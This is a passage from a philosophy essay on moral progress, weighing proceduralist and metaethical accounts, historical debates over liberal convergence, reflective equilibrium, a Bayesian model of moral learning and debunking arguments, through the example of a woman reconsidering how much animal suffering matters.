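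Taylor thinks some moral changes have this structure. In the mid-eighteenth century, French authorities could still torture a condemned man to death before a crowd. On his account, the spectators thought pain mattered, but they also believed that a terrible crime disturbed a cosmic order and that only a terrible punishment could restore it. People who no longer believe in that order have one less reason to discount the pain, and they can explain why the punishment once seemed right.

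He also describes cases in which a person can recognise the change in view itself as the correction of an error. Pete, a boy who screams at his parents and bullies his younger siblings, half-consciously believes that the eldest child deserves more. When he puts this belief into words, he finds that he does not accept it. He does not need a general theory of family duties to know that his new view is better, because he reached it by clearing up a confusion.

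Ruth can try the same comparison. Let A be her earlier view, that animal suffering counts for little, and B her later one, that it matters greatly. While she held A, the thought of a dog in a pig's crate appalled her, but she could not say why pigs were different. B explains why she could not, and her enjoyment of meat helps explain why she believed A anyway.

A defender of A might explain B as a mistake by saying that Ruth has spent too much time with pets and too little on farms, and that she reads human feelings into hens. Her horror about the dog would then be sentimental too. This explanation has some plausibility, so the case is less one-sided than Galileo's. But if Ruth cannot honestly give up the belief that torturing a dog is wrong because of what it does to the dog, she would lose something by going back to A.

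A more careful defender of A would admit that animal pain is bad but say that something outweighs it. Many people once thought that animals exist for human use, and they could give a pig's pain less weight for that reason, much as people who believed in a cosmic order could give less weight to a criminal's pain. Someone who no longer believes that animals exist for human use needs another reason, and slightly cheaper eggs may not be a good enough one. Ruth therefore has some support for moving away from A. But the comparison does not establish how far she should move, and a 30% credence that animal suffering matters greatly might fit the argument as well as her 60%.

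Taylor claims no more than this for his method. B can be better than A while a third view is better than both, and he allows that reason may be unable to settle some disputes between very different cultures. People are also good at telling flattering stories about their own changes of mind. If Ruth goes back to eating meat at fifty, she may say she only gave it up to please her friends. Both of her stories could sound convincing, so she would also need evidence about what actually motivated her.

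### The circularity objection

Kitcher chose his three historical cases because he was already confident that they were improvements. Lane openly describes this approach, quoting the philosopher Lowe's advice to study beliefs that we "independently judge to deserve our epistemic confidence". But if we use good outcomes to identify good methods, outcomes seem to have been the standard all along.

The simplest version of this objection fails, because the way we identify something can differ from what makes it that thing. People first identified gold by its colour and weight. Chemists later studied samples that everyone agreed were gold and found that having atoms with 79 protons makes something gold. Studying abolition might likewise lead us to a procedure that makes a change count as progress.

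Lane treats this as an empirical bet, since it assumes that all the clear cases came about through a single procedure. Historians might find that the methods used in abolition and gay rights had little in common. Kitcher also expects people's idea of the ideal conversation to keep developing, so they might later revise the lessons they drew from their first examples.

The comparison with gold fails when the method conflicts with our judgments about particular cases. If a chemist tells a miner that his shiny lump is pyrite, the miner should believe her. But if an ideal conversation ended with a decision to restore slavery, most of us would conclude that something had gone wrong in the conversation rather than doubt abolition. Lane holds that abolition is so central to what people mean by "moral progress" that no acceptable theory can contradict it. Some outcomes are therefore enough to justify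 rejecting the method's result. A procedure could still settle less central questions, where Kitcher expects more than one acceptable answer.

The first of two further difficulties that Lane raises for pure proceduralism concerns a society in which every woman accepts that only men should study. Nobody complains, so the procedure never starts. Kitcher intends his periodic reviews for cases like this, but Lane doubts that a pure proceduralist can explain why anyone has a duty to hold them. Pointing out that the women formed their beliefs under male authority does not help, because on a pure account there is no independent truth that those beliefs could get wrong. The proceduralist must either admit that nobody does wrong by leaving things as they are or give up the pure account by appealing to an outside standard, for example that wider opportunities are better.

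Lane is willing to give up the duty, arguing that people almost always need someone else to tell them that something is morally wrong. That is somewhat plausible when the victims are adults who can speak, but much harder to accept when they are babies or hens, whose failure to complain is no evidence that they are being treated well.

The other difficulty is explaining why moral progress matters. Kitcher's procedure helps people avoid the problems that limited sympathy causes. If these problems are bad only because people find them unpleasant, the procedure serves people's interests, and Lane objects that this is a matter of prudence rather than morality. If greater sympathy is good in itself, then progress is being judged by a standard that doesn't come from the procedure.

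Lane concludes that Kitcher's version struggles with these demands but that pure proceduralism remains "an exciting open question". Shared practices might create moral facts roughly as they create money. A banknote really is worth ten pounds, but only because people jointly treat it as worth that much. This seems a poor model for Ruth's question, because it implies that if people followed the right procedure and agreed to ignore hens, they would make it true that hens do not matter. Ruth was not wondering what people might agree to.

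Imperfect proceduralism avoids most of these problems. Ruth can treat an inclusive, well-informed discussion like a fair trial, whose verdict deserves some trust but may be wrong. She can also use clear cases such as abolition to find out which procedures are reliable. This is not circular, because she never claimed that a change is good because of the procedure that produced it. But a jury can be mistaken only because there is a fact about who committed the crime, and an imperfect proceduralist needs something similar for a moral discussion to get right or wrong.

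## Does moral progress require moral truth?

Philosophers disagree about whether there are moral facts, which people could be right or wrong about in the way a jury can be right or wrong about a crime. This question belongs to *metaethics*, the part of philosophy that asks what moral judgments are and what, if anything, makes them true. If there are no moral facts, it may seem that Ruth's new view of animals can only be different from her old one, not better.

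That conclusion follows only if "better" means "closer to facts that hold whatever anyone thinks". Realists mean this by "better", but constructivists, relativists and expressivists mean other things. Error theorists think that nothing is morally better than anything else.

### Realism and constructivism

*Moral realists* hold that some moral claims are true and that their truth does not depend on what anyone thinks or feels. If animal suffering matters greatly, it already did when Ruth was thirty and thought otherwise. On this view, people make progress when their beliefs get closer to the moral facts, or when their conduct and institutions fit those facts better. Someone can be unsure about a moral question much as she can be unsure whether a large number is prime, because the question has an answer that she doesn't know.

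Realists can easily make sense of moral uncertainty, but they have to explain how anyone finds out what the moral facts are. Their view is also compatible with a history of steady moral decline, since those facts could exist without anybody noticing them.

In *Functionalist Conceptions of Moral Progress and the Plurality of Ways of Life*, Sodoma associates realism with the expectation that progress will lead all societies to the same moral outlook. She warns that this expectation helps people portray colonial rule as a necessary evil. But realists may not have to expect agreement. Sarah McGrath, whom Sodoma cites, denies that they must expect it even among fully informed and rational people. A single moral truth can also require different customs in different places. For example, a duty to protect tenants from the cold requires more of a landlord in Norway than of one in Singapore.

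*Constructivists* think that there are moral truths but that people in some sense make them. Kitcher thinks these truths depend on what people would endorse in an ideal conversation. Other constructivists think of moral norms as tools for living together. David Wong holds that morality helps people cooperate and helps each person reconcile her own conflicting inclinations. David Velleman thinks that people need to make sense of one another, which they can do only if they share ways of thinking and acting. Sodoma explains that on such functional accounts, a change is progress if it helps the norms serve their function. Nobody has to know what a perfect society would be like to apply this test, and two societies could both keep improving without becoming more alike.

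If Ruth is a constructivist, she might be unsure what an ideal conversation about hens would conclude, or whether people would live together better without cages. These questions are hard, but they are largely about what people would say and do. Moral uncertainty, as defined at the start, is uncertainty that would remain even if she knew all the non-moral facts. A constructivist can be morally uncertain in this sense mainly about which conversation or which function of morality matters.

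### Relativism

*Moral relativists* hold that a moral claim is true or false only relative to some standpoint, such as the standards of a culture. Some of them, Sauer and colleagues note, reject talk of progress altogether, because comparing two cultures would require a standard that belongs to neither. Critics accept the connection and turn it against relativism:

1. If relativism is true, no change is moral progress.
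2. The abolition of slavery was moral progress.
3. Therefore relativism is false.

A relativist can deny the first premise. Someone whose standards condemn slavery can sincerely say that abolition was an improvement. She doesn't need a neutral standpoint to say so, just as she doesn't need a neutral language to correct a mistake in English.

The critic may answer that this makes it too easy for a change to count as progress. A slaveholder could call abolition a decline, and the relativist must admit that his claim is true relative to his standards, just as hers is true relative to her own. Yudkowsky's random walk is also a problem for her, because any path that ends at one's own standards will look like progress. The relativist can reply that people often misunderstand or violate the standards they hold. If a slaveholder professes that all men are created equal, the relativist can criticise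 him by his own principles. But if he is consistent and has no such commitments, she can only say that he is wrong by her standards.

Wong and Velleman both call themselves relativists, but they think a norm must help people live together to be valid. This requirement rules out some norms while still allowing more than one option. It may not rule out slavery, however, unless slaves are among the people whose cooperation counts.

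A relativist can be unsure what her society's standards, or her own deepest ones, imply about hens, but not whether those standards are correct, because she thinks nothing beyond them could make them correct or incorrect. On this view, Ruth's move from 10% to 60% would correct an error if she had misread her standards at thirty, but would only replace one view with another if the standards themselves had changed.

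### Expressivism and the strength of desires

*Expressivists* hold that a moral sentence expresses an attitude, such as disapproval, rather than a belief about a moral fact. When Ruth says that it is wrong to cage hens, she expresses disapproval of it. When she calls her change of view an improvement, she expresses approval of the change. Leading expressivists still want to speak of moral truth and evidence. MacAskill and colleagues report that they also want to explain moral uncertainty, not deny it, though this has turned out to be difficult.

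Michael Smith pointed out in 2002 that moral judgments vary both in how important people think something is and in how sure they are of it. Suppose Ruth is 60% sure that caging hens is a grave wrong, while her brother is certain that it is a minor one. If a moral judgment is a desire, its strength alone cannot represent both importance and certainty. Either of them could have a moderate aversion to cages.

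How firmly a person holds on to the desire may not represent how certain she is. MacAskill and colleagues describe someone who swings between strong moral opinions depending on which newspaper she reads. She may be very sure of each opinion, although none is stable.

Another proposal uses desires about desires. The strength of Ruth's desire to avoid cages would represent importance, and the strength of her desire to *have* that desire would represent certainty. MacAskill and colleagues object with a case that we can adapt to Ruth. If a demon threatened to harm her family unless she wanted to avoid cages, she would strongly desire to want to avoid them but be no surer that cages were wrong.

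James Lenman represents certainty by an ordinary belief. On his account, Ruth is 60% sure that cages are wrong if she is 60% confident that an improved version of herself, perhaps cleverer and fully informed, would disapprove of them. The strength of that disapproval represents importance, so the account separates certainty from importance. But Lenman has to describe the improved Ruth in non-moral terms to avoid circularity. Ruth could then know exactly what the improved Ruth would feel and still wonder whether those feelings are a good guide to right and wrong. Lenman's account leaves out this distinctively moral doubt.

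Michael Ridge tries to include it by adding the strength of Ruth's desire to do what her ideal adviser would approve of, relative to her other desires. But this has the odd result that falling in love, by strengthening some of Ruth's other desires, would automatically make her less certain about morality.

Andrew Sepielli's reply to Smith is more promising. He borrows the attitude of "being for" something from the philosopher Mark Schroeder. Ruth is moderately *for* blaming people *severely* for caging hens, while her brother is strongly for blaming them mildly. The degree of being for represents certainty and the degree of blame represents importance, so certainty and importance can vary independently.

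MacAskill and colleagues doubt that being for something can play the role of confidence. Depression might make Ruth less for blaming people even if she remained just as sure that they had acted wrongly. Belief also has a maximum, complete certainty, but it is unclear what it would be to want something completely. Sepielli answers that everyone is completely for either blaming or not blaming, just as everyone is certain that an act is either wrong or not wrong. But then Ruth, who is only moderately for blaming, must prefer "blaming or not blaming" to blaming, and it is hard to see what this preference could lead her to do. Sepielli has therefore not yet shown that the second quantity he has found is certainty.

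Andy Egan raised a different problem in 2007. Some expressivists, including Simon Blackburn, explain worrying that one's view is mistaken as worrying that one would give it up after improving, for example by becoming better informed or more sympathetic. Suppose one of Ruth's views is stable, meaning she would keep it through every such improvement. On this account she cannot regard it as mistaken, because a mistaken view is one she would give up. Yet she can think a bigot's stable views are mistaken. She therefore seems to have a guarantee against fundamental error that she denies to other people.

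An expressivist can reply that giving up a view after improvement is a common sign that the view was mistaken, but isn't what makes it mistaken. Ruth may be unsure which changes in herself would be improvements. If she now values calm reflection above everything, she can wonder whether it would make her callous, and so whether she should trust a view that survived it. This seems to me to describe humility correctly, but it relies on her being unsure about a standard, so expressivists still need a good answer to Smith. Even without the reply, Egan's guarantee would not comfort Ruth much, since she cannot tell which of her views are stable.

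### Error theory

*Error theorists* agree with realists that moral judgments are meant to describe facts, but think there are no such facts. On their view, the claim that slavery is wrong is false, and so is the claim that abolition was a moral duty. Abolition made millions of people freer, and an error theorist can welcome that, but she cannot consistently call it moral progress. She can still measure how well people achieve what they want, or whether their opinions are consistent and well informed.

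Someone certain of error theory has no reason to wonder whether hens matter morally, just as someone certain there are no witches does not wonder whether her neighbour is one. But Ruth can be unsure whether error theory is true. Sauer and colleagues observe that if moral judgments are never true or justified, we cannot know that a change was progress. For the same reason, we could not know that it was decline.

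### Do moral facts explain the spread of liberal values?

Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, argues that history is evidence for realism because realism best explains the spread of liberal values. By liberal values he means the moral equality of persons, respect for individual dignity and opposition to gratuitous violence and coercion. In 1800 no country was a democracy by modern standards, and many societies accepted slavery. Today about half of all countries are democracies, and slavery is illegal in every country. Huemer finds similar changes in attitudes to war, torture, conquest and women's rights.

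Huemer thinks the speed and coherence of these changes are hard to explain without moral truth. Biological evolution is far too slow to account for them. Racial segregation was respectable in parts of the United States until the 1960s, and genetic change can't explain why it stopped being so. Economic and cultural causes work faster, and slavery may have declined because industrial economies had less use for it. But he thinks it would be a great coincidence if unrelated causes had turned people against torture and in favour of votes for women at around the same time, since all these changes reflect one coherent outlook.

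He compares the history of ethics with that of science. Ancient peoples gave very different accounts of how the Earth was formed, but astronomers in Japan, Egypt and Venezuela now agree. If liberalism is true and people have some ability to recognise moral truths, we would expect moral views to converge slowly in the same way.

Huemer thinks that people can grasp some moral truths by reason, as they grasp mathematical truths, once they overcome the biases that culture and evolution gave them. He does not claim that moral facts act on people like physical forces. On Sauer and colleagues' summary of his view, moral insights spread because people with greater cognitive ability tend to be both less biased and more influential.

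Other realists give moral facts a more direct role. Sauer and colleagues cite Peter Railton and Joshua Cohen for the idea that injustice makes societies less stable, and Luco for the point that people often adopt progressive values only after a change is under way. If enslaved people run away and revolt, slavery may weaken before most free people condemn it. But an anti-realist can accept this whole story and say that the enslaved people's interests and resistance fully explain why slavery weakened. The story supports realism only if injustice consists in something like the frustration of those interests, a definition that some realists accept but their opponents can reject.

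*A debunking explanation for moral progress* (Cofnas 2019) offers a rival explanation that avoids Huemer's coincidence. Most people dislike being beaten, robbed or ruled by force, and they often demand better treatment when they get the chance, whether or not any moral truth supports their demands. Cofnas thinks that dominant males ruled early human bands, much as they rule groups of chimpanzees, until hunter-gatherers overthrew them and established equality, at least among adult men. Farming later brought back hierarchies, with armies to defend them, which made resistance harder. On this account, the modern liberal trend is partly a return to an older arrangement.

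Cofnas adds that people in safer and more liberal societies become less used to violence and more inclined to empathise with strangers, which encourages further reform. Self-interest and empathy could affect many issues at once. In explaining Indian independence, Huemer emphasises that the British had a conscience that earlier conquerors lacked, while Cofnas emphasises that colonised people fought for better treatment.

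Self-interest can't explain growing concern for animals, which can't campaign for themselves, so empathy must explain most of it. Cofnas argues that empathy does not track moral truth, because natural selection alone can explain why people have it. A realist could object that eyesight also evolved, yet it tracks truths about the world. Braddock and Rosenberg (2012), in *Reconstruction in Moral Philosophy?*, make a related point about social reformers. If moral truths depend on everyone's interests, impartial empathy could help people find those truths by making them notice interests they would otherwise ignore.

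This objection shows that Cofnas has not proved empathy unreliable. But it assumes that other people's interests matter morally, and someone who doubts that moral facts exist will not grant this. Cofnas accepts that his argument does not disprove realism, though he gives some reasons to think his explanation fits the facts better. His more modest claim, that the spread of liberal values by itself supports neither realism nor anti-realism, seems correct.

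Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, also argues that the historical record fits anti-realism better, but he explains it differently. As Cofnas describes his view, societies that trade, exchange information and live through the same world wars come to share values, partly through conformity. On this view, it is partly an accident that the shared values are now liberal. Cofnas disagrees, because he thinks the pressure towards liberalism comes from within every society. If an illiberal power came to dominate world culture, Hopster's account suggests its values might spread in much the same way, while Cofnas's account predicts that people would keep resisting them.

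None of this helps Ruth much. Huemer's liberalism concerns the equality of *persons*, so even if his argument succeeded, she could not use it to work out how much a hen's suffering counts.

### Norms as solutions to failures of cooperation

Kitcher explains moral change without assuming prior moral facts. In *The Ethical Project* (2011), he argues that moral norms remedy "altruism failures", in which people do not respond enough to one another's needs and desires. Suppose two hungry families find a carcass and each wants all of it. A norm of equal shares may prevent a fight, and groups with such norms may do better than groups without them.

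Realists usually define moral progress as movement towards the truth. Kitcher instead defines truth in terms of progress, so that a moral claim is true if people would keep it through an indefinite series of progressive changes. He suggests honesty as a candidate, since people will need it for as long as they communicate.

One worry is that Kitcher derives an "ought" from an "is", which David Hume thought illegitimate. Even if people made norms for a purpose, that does not seem to show that anyone ought to serve it. Braddock and Rosenberg compare Kitcher's basic norms to the advice to use a Phillips screwdriver for a Phillips screw. Such advice follows from facts about screws, but only for someone who wants to drive one. Sodoma reports a different reply from Wong, who identifies morality's functions partly by adjusting moral principles and judgments about cases until they fit together. Wong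 does not derive an "ought" from an "is" because he relies on moral judgments from the start, but this also means that a functional standard is not neutral.

Braddock and Rosenberg also question Kitcher's history, which dates the first moral norms to at least 50,000 years ago. They argue that people must have needed norms much earlier to develop language, teach one another to make tools and share childcare, so morality probably has more than one source.

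Their more serious objection is that perhaps no norm would survive every future change in the conditions of human life, in which case there would be no moral truths in Kitcher's sense. Scientists can hope to agree in the end because the laws of nature stay the same, but human circumstances change. If there is food for only one of two starving people, equal shares may kill both. If a new source of energy ended scarcity, there might be no altruism failures left to remedy, yet most of us would still think that moral norms had force.

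Kitcher could still say that a norm of equal shares was an improvement for the two families at the time. This more local standard is useful for judging how people treat one another, but much less useful for hens, because people can cooperate well while keeping hens in cages. Someone who calls the cages an altruism failure must already think that people should respond to what hens want.

### Which standards of progress survive?

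| Position | Standards it can keep | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | Welfare, respect or any other standard, if it is the true one | People may be unable to find out which one is true |
| Constructivism | Ideal agreement, or norms that do their job better | Other standards count only if the procedure or function supports them |
| Relativism | Any standard within the judge's own standpoint | It gives no further sense in which a consistent rival is mistaken |
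| Expressivism | Any standard the speaker endorses | It is hard to explain what it is to be unsure about that standard |
| Error theory | Non-moral standards, such as happiness or consistency | None of them measures moral progress |

Moral progress requires that error theory be false, but it does not require realism. Pure proceduralism needs something like constructivism, the view that the right procedure makes a moral claim true. Imperfect proceduralism fits realism most naturally, but constructivists can accept it too if they treat actual debate as a fallible guide to the conclusion an ideal debate would reach.

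Ruth doesn't have to choose among these positions before she thinks about hens. Her comparison of pigs with dogs is useful under most of them. For a realist, it is evidence about how much pigs matter. For a relativist or an expressivist, it suggests that her attitude to pigs conflicts with standards she already holds. The positions differ more about whether she could still be wrong after removing every such conflict. A realist thinks she could, and would tell her to keep looking for mistakes.

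## How could someone learn better moral views?

A person who suspects that some of her moral views are mistaken can compare them with one another, ask the people those views affect, or live differently and see what happens. Philosophers have turned each of these into a method, but each method can also make someone more confident in a wrong view.

### Reflective equilibrium

A person reaches reflective equilibrium by adjusting her principles and her judgments about cases until they fit together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, this is the dominant method in moral and political philosophy, and philosophers who test a principle against examples are probably using it.

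John Rawls, who made the method of reflective equilibrium famous, started with "considered judgments". A person makes these without hesitation, when she knows the relevant facts, is not frightened or upset, and does not stand to gain or lose by the answer. She then looks for principles that would explain these judgments. If a principle conflicts with a judgment, she may revise either one.

Ruth might start by judging that it is wrong to kick a dog for fun but fine to buy the cheapest eggs. The principle that it is wrong to cause serious pain for a small benefit explains the first judgment but conflicts with the second. She could stop buying the eggs. She could also limit the principle to pets, but then she would have to explain why pets are special.

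In the narrow form of the method, Ruth only makes her initial judgments more consistent. In the wide form, which Rawls endorsed, she also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and theories from other fields, such as those about animal minds. She may then reject many of her initial judgments. Nobody could consider every relevant principle and argument, so in practice philosophers compare a few familiar ones.

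A set of beliefs can fit together without supporting one another. Suppose Ruth's brother thinks that hens hardly suffer only because he is sure that buying cheap eggs is fine. His belief about hens then gives him no further reason to think that buying the eggs is fine. The philosopher Norman Daniels therefore proposed an "independence constraint", which requires background theories to rest on different judgments from those that support the principle in question.

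Even with this constraint, people who start with terrible judgments may end up with terrible principles. A man convinced he must sometimes kill strangers at random could find a principle that fits his conviction. One remedy is to exclude unjustified beliefs from the start, but most defenders of the method reply that we cannot tell which beliefs are justified until we have considered the relevant arguments. Rechnitzer and Schmidt, in *Reflective Equilibrium is Enough*, would drop even Rawls's conditions on considered judgments, because they think people deal with distorted judgments better by correcting them during the process than by screening them out beforehand.

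The encyclopedia gives a good example in their favour. Someone with far-right views may feel a faint attraction to equality. If he discards every judgment he has little confidence in, he loses the ones most likely to change his mind. But this does not help the would-be killer if he has no better judgments to draw on. Knight argues in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* that we cannot derive moral principles from morally neutral facts, so we have little choice but to appeal to human judgment. That is a good reason to use our moral judgments, but it doesn't show that they are reliable.

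The lecture slides *reflective equilibrium* present the psychological objection that philosophers often rely on immediate judgments about situations unlike any they have met. Such quick judgments may work well only in familiar circumstances. Elizabeth Anderson makes a similar complaint in the Prindle Institute for Ethics' podcast episode *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018). She discusses Judith Jarvis Thomson's thought experiment in which people grow from seeds that drift through the window and take root in the carpet. If humans reproduced like that, society would be so different that Anderson does not think our intuitions about it would tell us anything about abortion. She adds that people often regret carefully considered real decisions, so they should trust imaginary ones even less.

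Ruth's judgment about kicking a dog avoids this objection, because most people have met dogs. Her judgment about eggs is more vulnerable to it, since few people who buy eggs have been inside a shed with thousands of caged hens.

### Treating like cases alike

A person can also look for inconsistencies without relying on a general principle, as Ruth did when she compared pigs with dogs. Someone who judges two similar cases differently and finds no relevant difference between them has to change one of the judgments.

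Anderson uses this kind of reasoning to find a bias in Nicolas de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French philosopher who opposed slavery and supported equal rights for women. He wanted women to have their rights immediately because denying them was unjust. He said slavery violated rights too, but he proposed to free slaves so gradually that most of those born in his day would have worked for decades first. He wanted the delay because he feared that sudden emancipation would wreck the economy and ruin the slaveholders. But the slaveholders owed their fortunes to the injustice he wanted to end, and it is hard to imagine him asking women to wait so that their husbands could adjust.

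Showing that two judgments conflict does not show which of them is wrong. Many people say they care about animals but eat meat from factory farms, and they could resolve the conflict by ceasing to care about animals. *Notes on the possibility of moral progress* treats this as conceivable but unlikely. Slaveholders could also accept the rule that we should treat others as we would want to be treated, but deny that black people were similar enough for it to apply.

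One sensible rule is to trust the judgments in which we have less of a stake. Ruth enjoyed meat at thirty, so her opinion of dogs was probably less biased than her opinion of pigs. But the rule seems to have an ugly consequence, because it might exclude a black worker's judgment about racial discrimination, since she has a stake in whether it is wrong. T. R. Edward suggests that she could start from a judgment in which she has less of a stake, such as that a university should not fire a man for a tattoo that has no bearing on his job. A principle that explains this judgment will probably also imply that firing people for their skin colour is wrong.

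Philosophers have a different kind of stake, since they may judge cases in whatever way suits their theories. *Reflective Equilibrium: Individual or Public?* recommends drawing judgments about cases from public opinion, because the public is less committed to particular principles. This helps with many questions, but it is less helpful when most of the public benefits from the practice being judged, as with the farming methods that keep eggs cheap.

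### Testimony and experiments in living

People affected by a practice often know things about it that nobody else does. Listening to them may change our beliefs about what the practice is like, how much it matters and what they would accept instead.

American slaveholders claimed that slaves were happier than poor workers in the North, whose employers could dismiss them in a recession. Anderson replies that slaves kept escaping to the North, but there was no stream of free workers going south to become slaves. She also counts everyday resistance, such as breaking tools or leaving the plantation without a pass, as testimony that slaves rejected the system.

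This evidence is very strong against the claim that slaves were better off enslaved. It is weaker against someone who admits that slavery made slaves miserable but thinks their misery does not matter. Testimony can also mislead when people are afraid to speak or have learned to expect very little. Hens cannot testify, but an experimenter can let a hen choose between a cage and an open pen. Her choice would be some evidence of which she prefers, but not of how much her preference should count.

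John Stuart Mill recommended a more active way to learn. In *On Liberty* he argued that there should be different "experiments of living" because people are imperfect and need to find out in practice what each way of life is worth. Anderson, who also draws on the philosopher John Dewey, applies the idea to moral rules. A group begins with the rules it has, tries different ones and asks whether everyone who must live under them finds the results acceptable.

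In *The Quest for Free Labor*, Anderson (2014) treats the end of slavery as a series of such experiments. Haiti, Jamaica and the United States each had to work out what free labour would be like. Many white abolitionists had already decided this by moral argument, but their conclusions would have left freed people with less freedom than they eventually obtained. Freed people disputed the terms of their work, which changed how others understood freedom and partly corrected racist beliefs about them.

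Anderson compares this participation to the blinding of a drug trial. Doctors who hope that a drug works may see improvement where there is none, so researchers conceal which patients received it. Powerful people are similarly inclined to think that everyone accepts the rules that benefit them. Protests, strikes and boycotts make this harder to believe. She claims that the resulting moral views deserve more confidence than views people reach without such a correction, not that they must be true.

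The comparison with medical trials is good but limited. Researchers usually agree on what would count as a cure before a trial starts, but people can judge a social change by different standards. After emancipation, a planter might have judged free labour by the sugar harvest, and a freed family by whether they could refuse to work on Sundays. Many people have also protested against changes we now consider just, such as the desegregation of American schools. Anderson can reply that protest corrects a bias only when it comes from people with less power, but white parents who opposed desegregation often thought they were the ones with less power.

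A movement's success doesn't prove that its moral views were right. According to the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, the religious slave trader John Newton looked back on his trade with horror only after abolitionists had begun to challenge it seriously. They may have given him better evidence or made his old opinion embarrassing. The historian Christopher Brown, in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, connects the start of the organised British campaign in the late 1780s with the American Revolution and its aftermath. If the timing depended on a war, we can infer little from it about when the arguments became convincing.

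### A Bayesian model of moral learning

All these methods give people something that might be evidence. Bayes' theorem, a rule of probability, determines how much a piece of evidence should change someone's credence.

Suppose Ruth has a credence of 0.2 that animal suffering matters greatly. She is about to study an argument about this, and she knows that arguments of this kind support the correct answer 80% of the time. If she were in this position with 100 different claims, about 20 would be true and 80 false.

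1. The arguments would favour 16 of the 20 true claims, and would mistakenly favour 16 of the 80 false ones. Of the 32 claims they favoured, half would be true. If the argument favours her claim, then, her credence should rise to 0.5.
2. The arguments would count against the other 4 true claims and the other 64 false ones. Only 4 of these 68 would be true. If the argument counts against her claim, her credence should therefore fall to about 0.06.

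One way to measure accuracy is to square the gap between a person's credence and the truth, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if false. Before Ruth studies the argument, her expected squared error is 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.16. Afterwards it is 0.32 × 0.25 + 0.68 × 0.055, or about 0.12, so she expects studying the argument to make her more accurate.

She does not know whether the argument will raise or lower her credence. Her average credence after hearing it is still 0.2, since a 32% chance of rising to 0.5 balances a 68% chance of falling to 0.06. If she expected the argument to raise her credence on average, she should raise it now.

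Ruth's expected gain is not guaranteed, because there is a 20% chance that the argument will mislead her. The calculation also uses her own starting credence. If animal suffering does not matter greatly, listening raises her expected squared error from 0.04 to about 0.05, because she was already fairly close to the truth. Ruth still has good reason to listen, though an observer who knew this might prefer that she didn't.

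In the model, Ruth knows how reliable the argument is. If she instead treats it as 80% reliable when it is no better than a coin toss, her expected squared error rises from 0.16 to about 0.21, so she would have done better to ignore it. With her starting credence, treating the argument as 80% reliable lowers her expected error only if its true reliability is above about 67%.

It also assumes that the evidence did not come from the view she is testing. If Ruth finds arguments for animals feeble only because she already thinks animals count for little, she learns nothing new from her reaction. Daniels's independence constraint guards against a similar mistake. A related mistake is to treat pieces of evidence as independent when they have a common source. Suppose three friends repeat to Ruth the same argument from a documentary. If she counts the first two friends' reports as independent, her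 credence rises from 0.2 to 0.5 and then to 0.8, although she has heard only one argument.

*Notes on the possibility of moral progress* points out that we know something about which moral arguments people find convincing, but have no theory of when they are right to be convinced. Testing a kind of argument on clear cases such as slavery would help, but the same kind of argument may be less reliable on harder questions, such as how to treat hens. The test could also be biased, because people tend to remember the arguments that led to conclusions they like.

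Ruth can still learn if she is unsure how reliable the argument is. Suppose she thinks it is equally likely to be 80% or 50% reliable. She should then treat it as 65% reliable. Her credence would rise to about 0.32 or fall to about 0.12, and her expected squared error would fall from 0.16 to about 0.15. This gain is much smaller, and she can expect it only if her doubts about the argument are reasonable.

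### Debunking explanations

A *debunking explanation* accounts for someone's moral intuition without assuming that the intuition is correct. If Ruth would find a moral claim intuitive whether or not it was true, her intuition is not evidence for the claim, and she should not change her credence in the claim because of it.

Evolution may have biased our moral views against outsiders. Sauer and colleagues describe the theory that early human groups competed with one another, so morality evolved to help people cooperate within their group and often made them hostile to outsiders. Some writers infer that people can never extend their moral concern very far. Buchanan and Powell reply that the theory cannot explain abolition or the human rights and animal rights movements, so our moral psychology must be more flexible than that. But even a tendency that people can overcome may distort their judgment.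 If natural selection would have made us care less about strangers regardless of how much they matter, our indifference to them is poor evidence that they matter less.

Other debunking explanations appeal to mistakes in everyday thinking. People would often rather give money to one identifiable person than to a much larger group they cannot picture. *Notes on the possibility of moral progress* uses a similar insensitivity to numbers to explain the belief that a small, very happy population is better than an enormous population of slightly happy people. This may account for part of the intuition, but it does not explain Jamieson's similar objection to adding one slightly happy person to a hundred, since anyone can imagine 101 people.

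Debunking an intuition weakens the support for a view but does not show that the view is false. Ruth's taste for meat casts doubt on her old view of pigs, but her years with pets also cast doubt on her new one. All her intuitions have causes, so if she rejected every intuition that has one, she would have none left.

Someone who learns what caused one of her moral views still needs to know whether that cause has anything to do with the truth, and she will usually have to rely on other moral judgments to decide. For example, someone who thinks we owe more to our own group will not accept that natural selection has misled us about strangers. Debunking moral views by explaining their causes is therefore more useful for correcting some of them in light of others than for judging them all without relying on any.

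### Past errors and present ones

Williams (2015) argues in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* that our society is probably doing something terrible without knowing it. He defines a moral catastrophe as serious, large-scale wrongdoing for which many members of a society share responsibility. American slavery was one, and he thinks people who bought what slaves produced shared responsibility for it even if they owned no slaves.

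Williams's first argument is an induction from history. Almost every other society has oppressed people for irrelevant reasons, fought unnecessary wars or approved of torture, and many of those responsible seem to have sincerely believed they were doing right. The Romans thought themselves civilised because they had given up human sacrifice, but they kept slaves and crucified people. They had made progress but did not see how much more they had to make. Williams thinks it would be a remarkable coincidence if ours were the first generation to get everything right, especially as he believes our parents were wrong about so much.

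A relativist could deny that a whole society can be mistaken about its own deepest standards, and some realists think an innocent mistake is never wrong. Williams replies that even a Nazi who sincerely believed he was improving the world would have lived a morally disastrous life. This will persuade most realists, his main audience. One could also object that many people in the past knew they were acting wrongly and did it anyway. Williams admits that he is not a historian and that his belief in their sincerity is largely an impression. If he is wrong, more past wrongdoing came from selfishness, and less from moral error, than he thinks.

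One might also object that the induction undermines itself, because we can call past societies mistaken only by trusting our own moral views, which the induction gives us reason to doubt. But Ruth can doubt her views in general and remain nearly certain that slavery was wrong. The case of slavery is enough to show that a confident society can make a terrible mistake.

The same history gives some reason for hope. *Moral Catastrophes and Progress* (2020) discusses Williams's argument alongside Huemer's claim that people have been moving towards correct values. If Huemer is right, people can find their moral mistakes, but continued improvement also suggests that they have not found them all. Free debate and votes for women probably help modern societies notice errors that the Romans would have missed, which is a reason to expect fewer errors than before, but still some.

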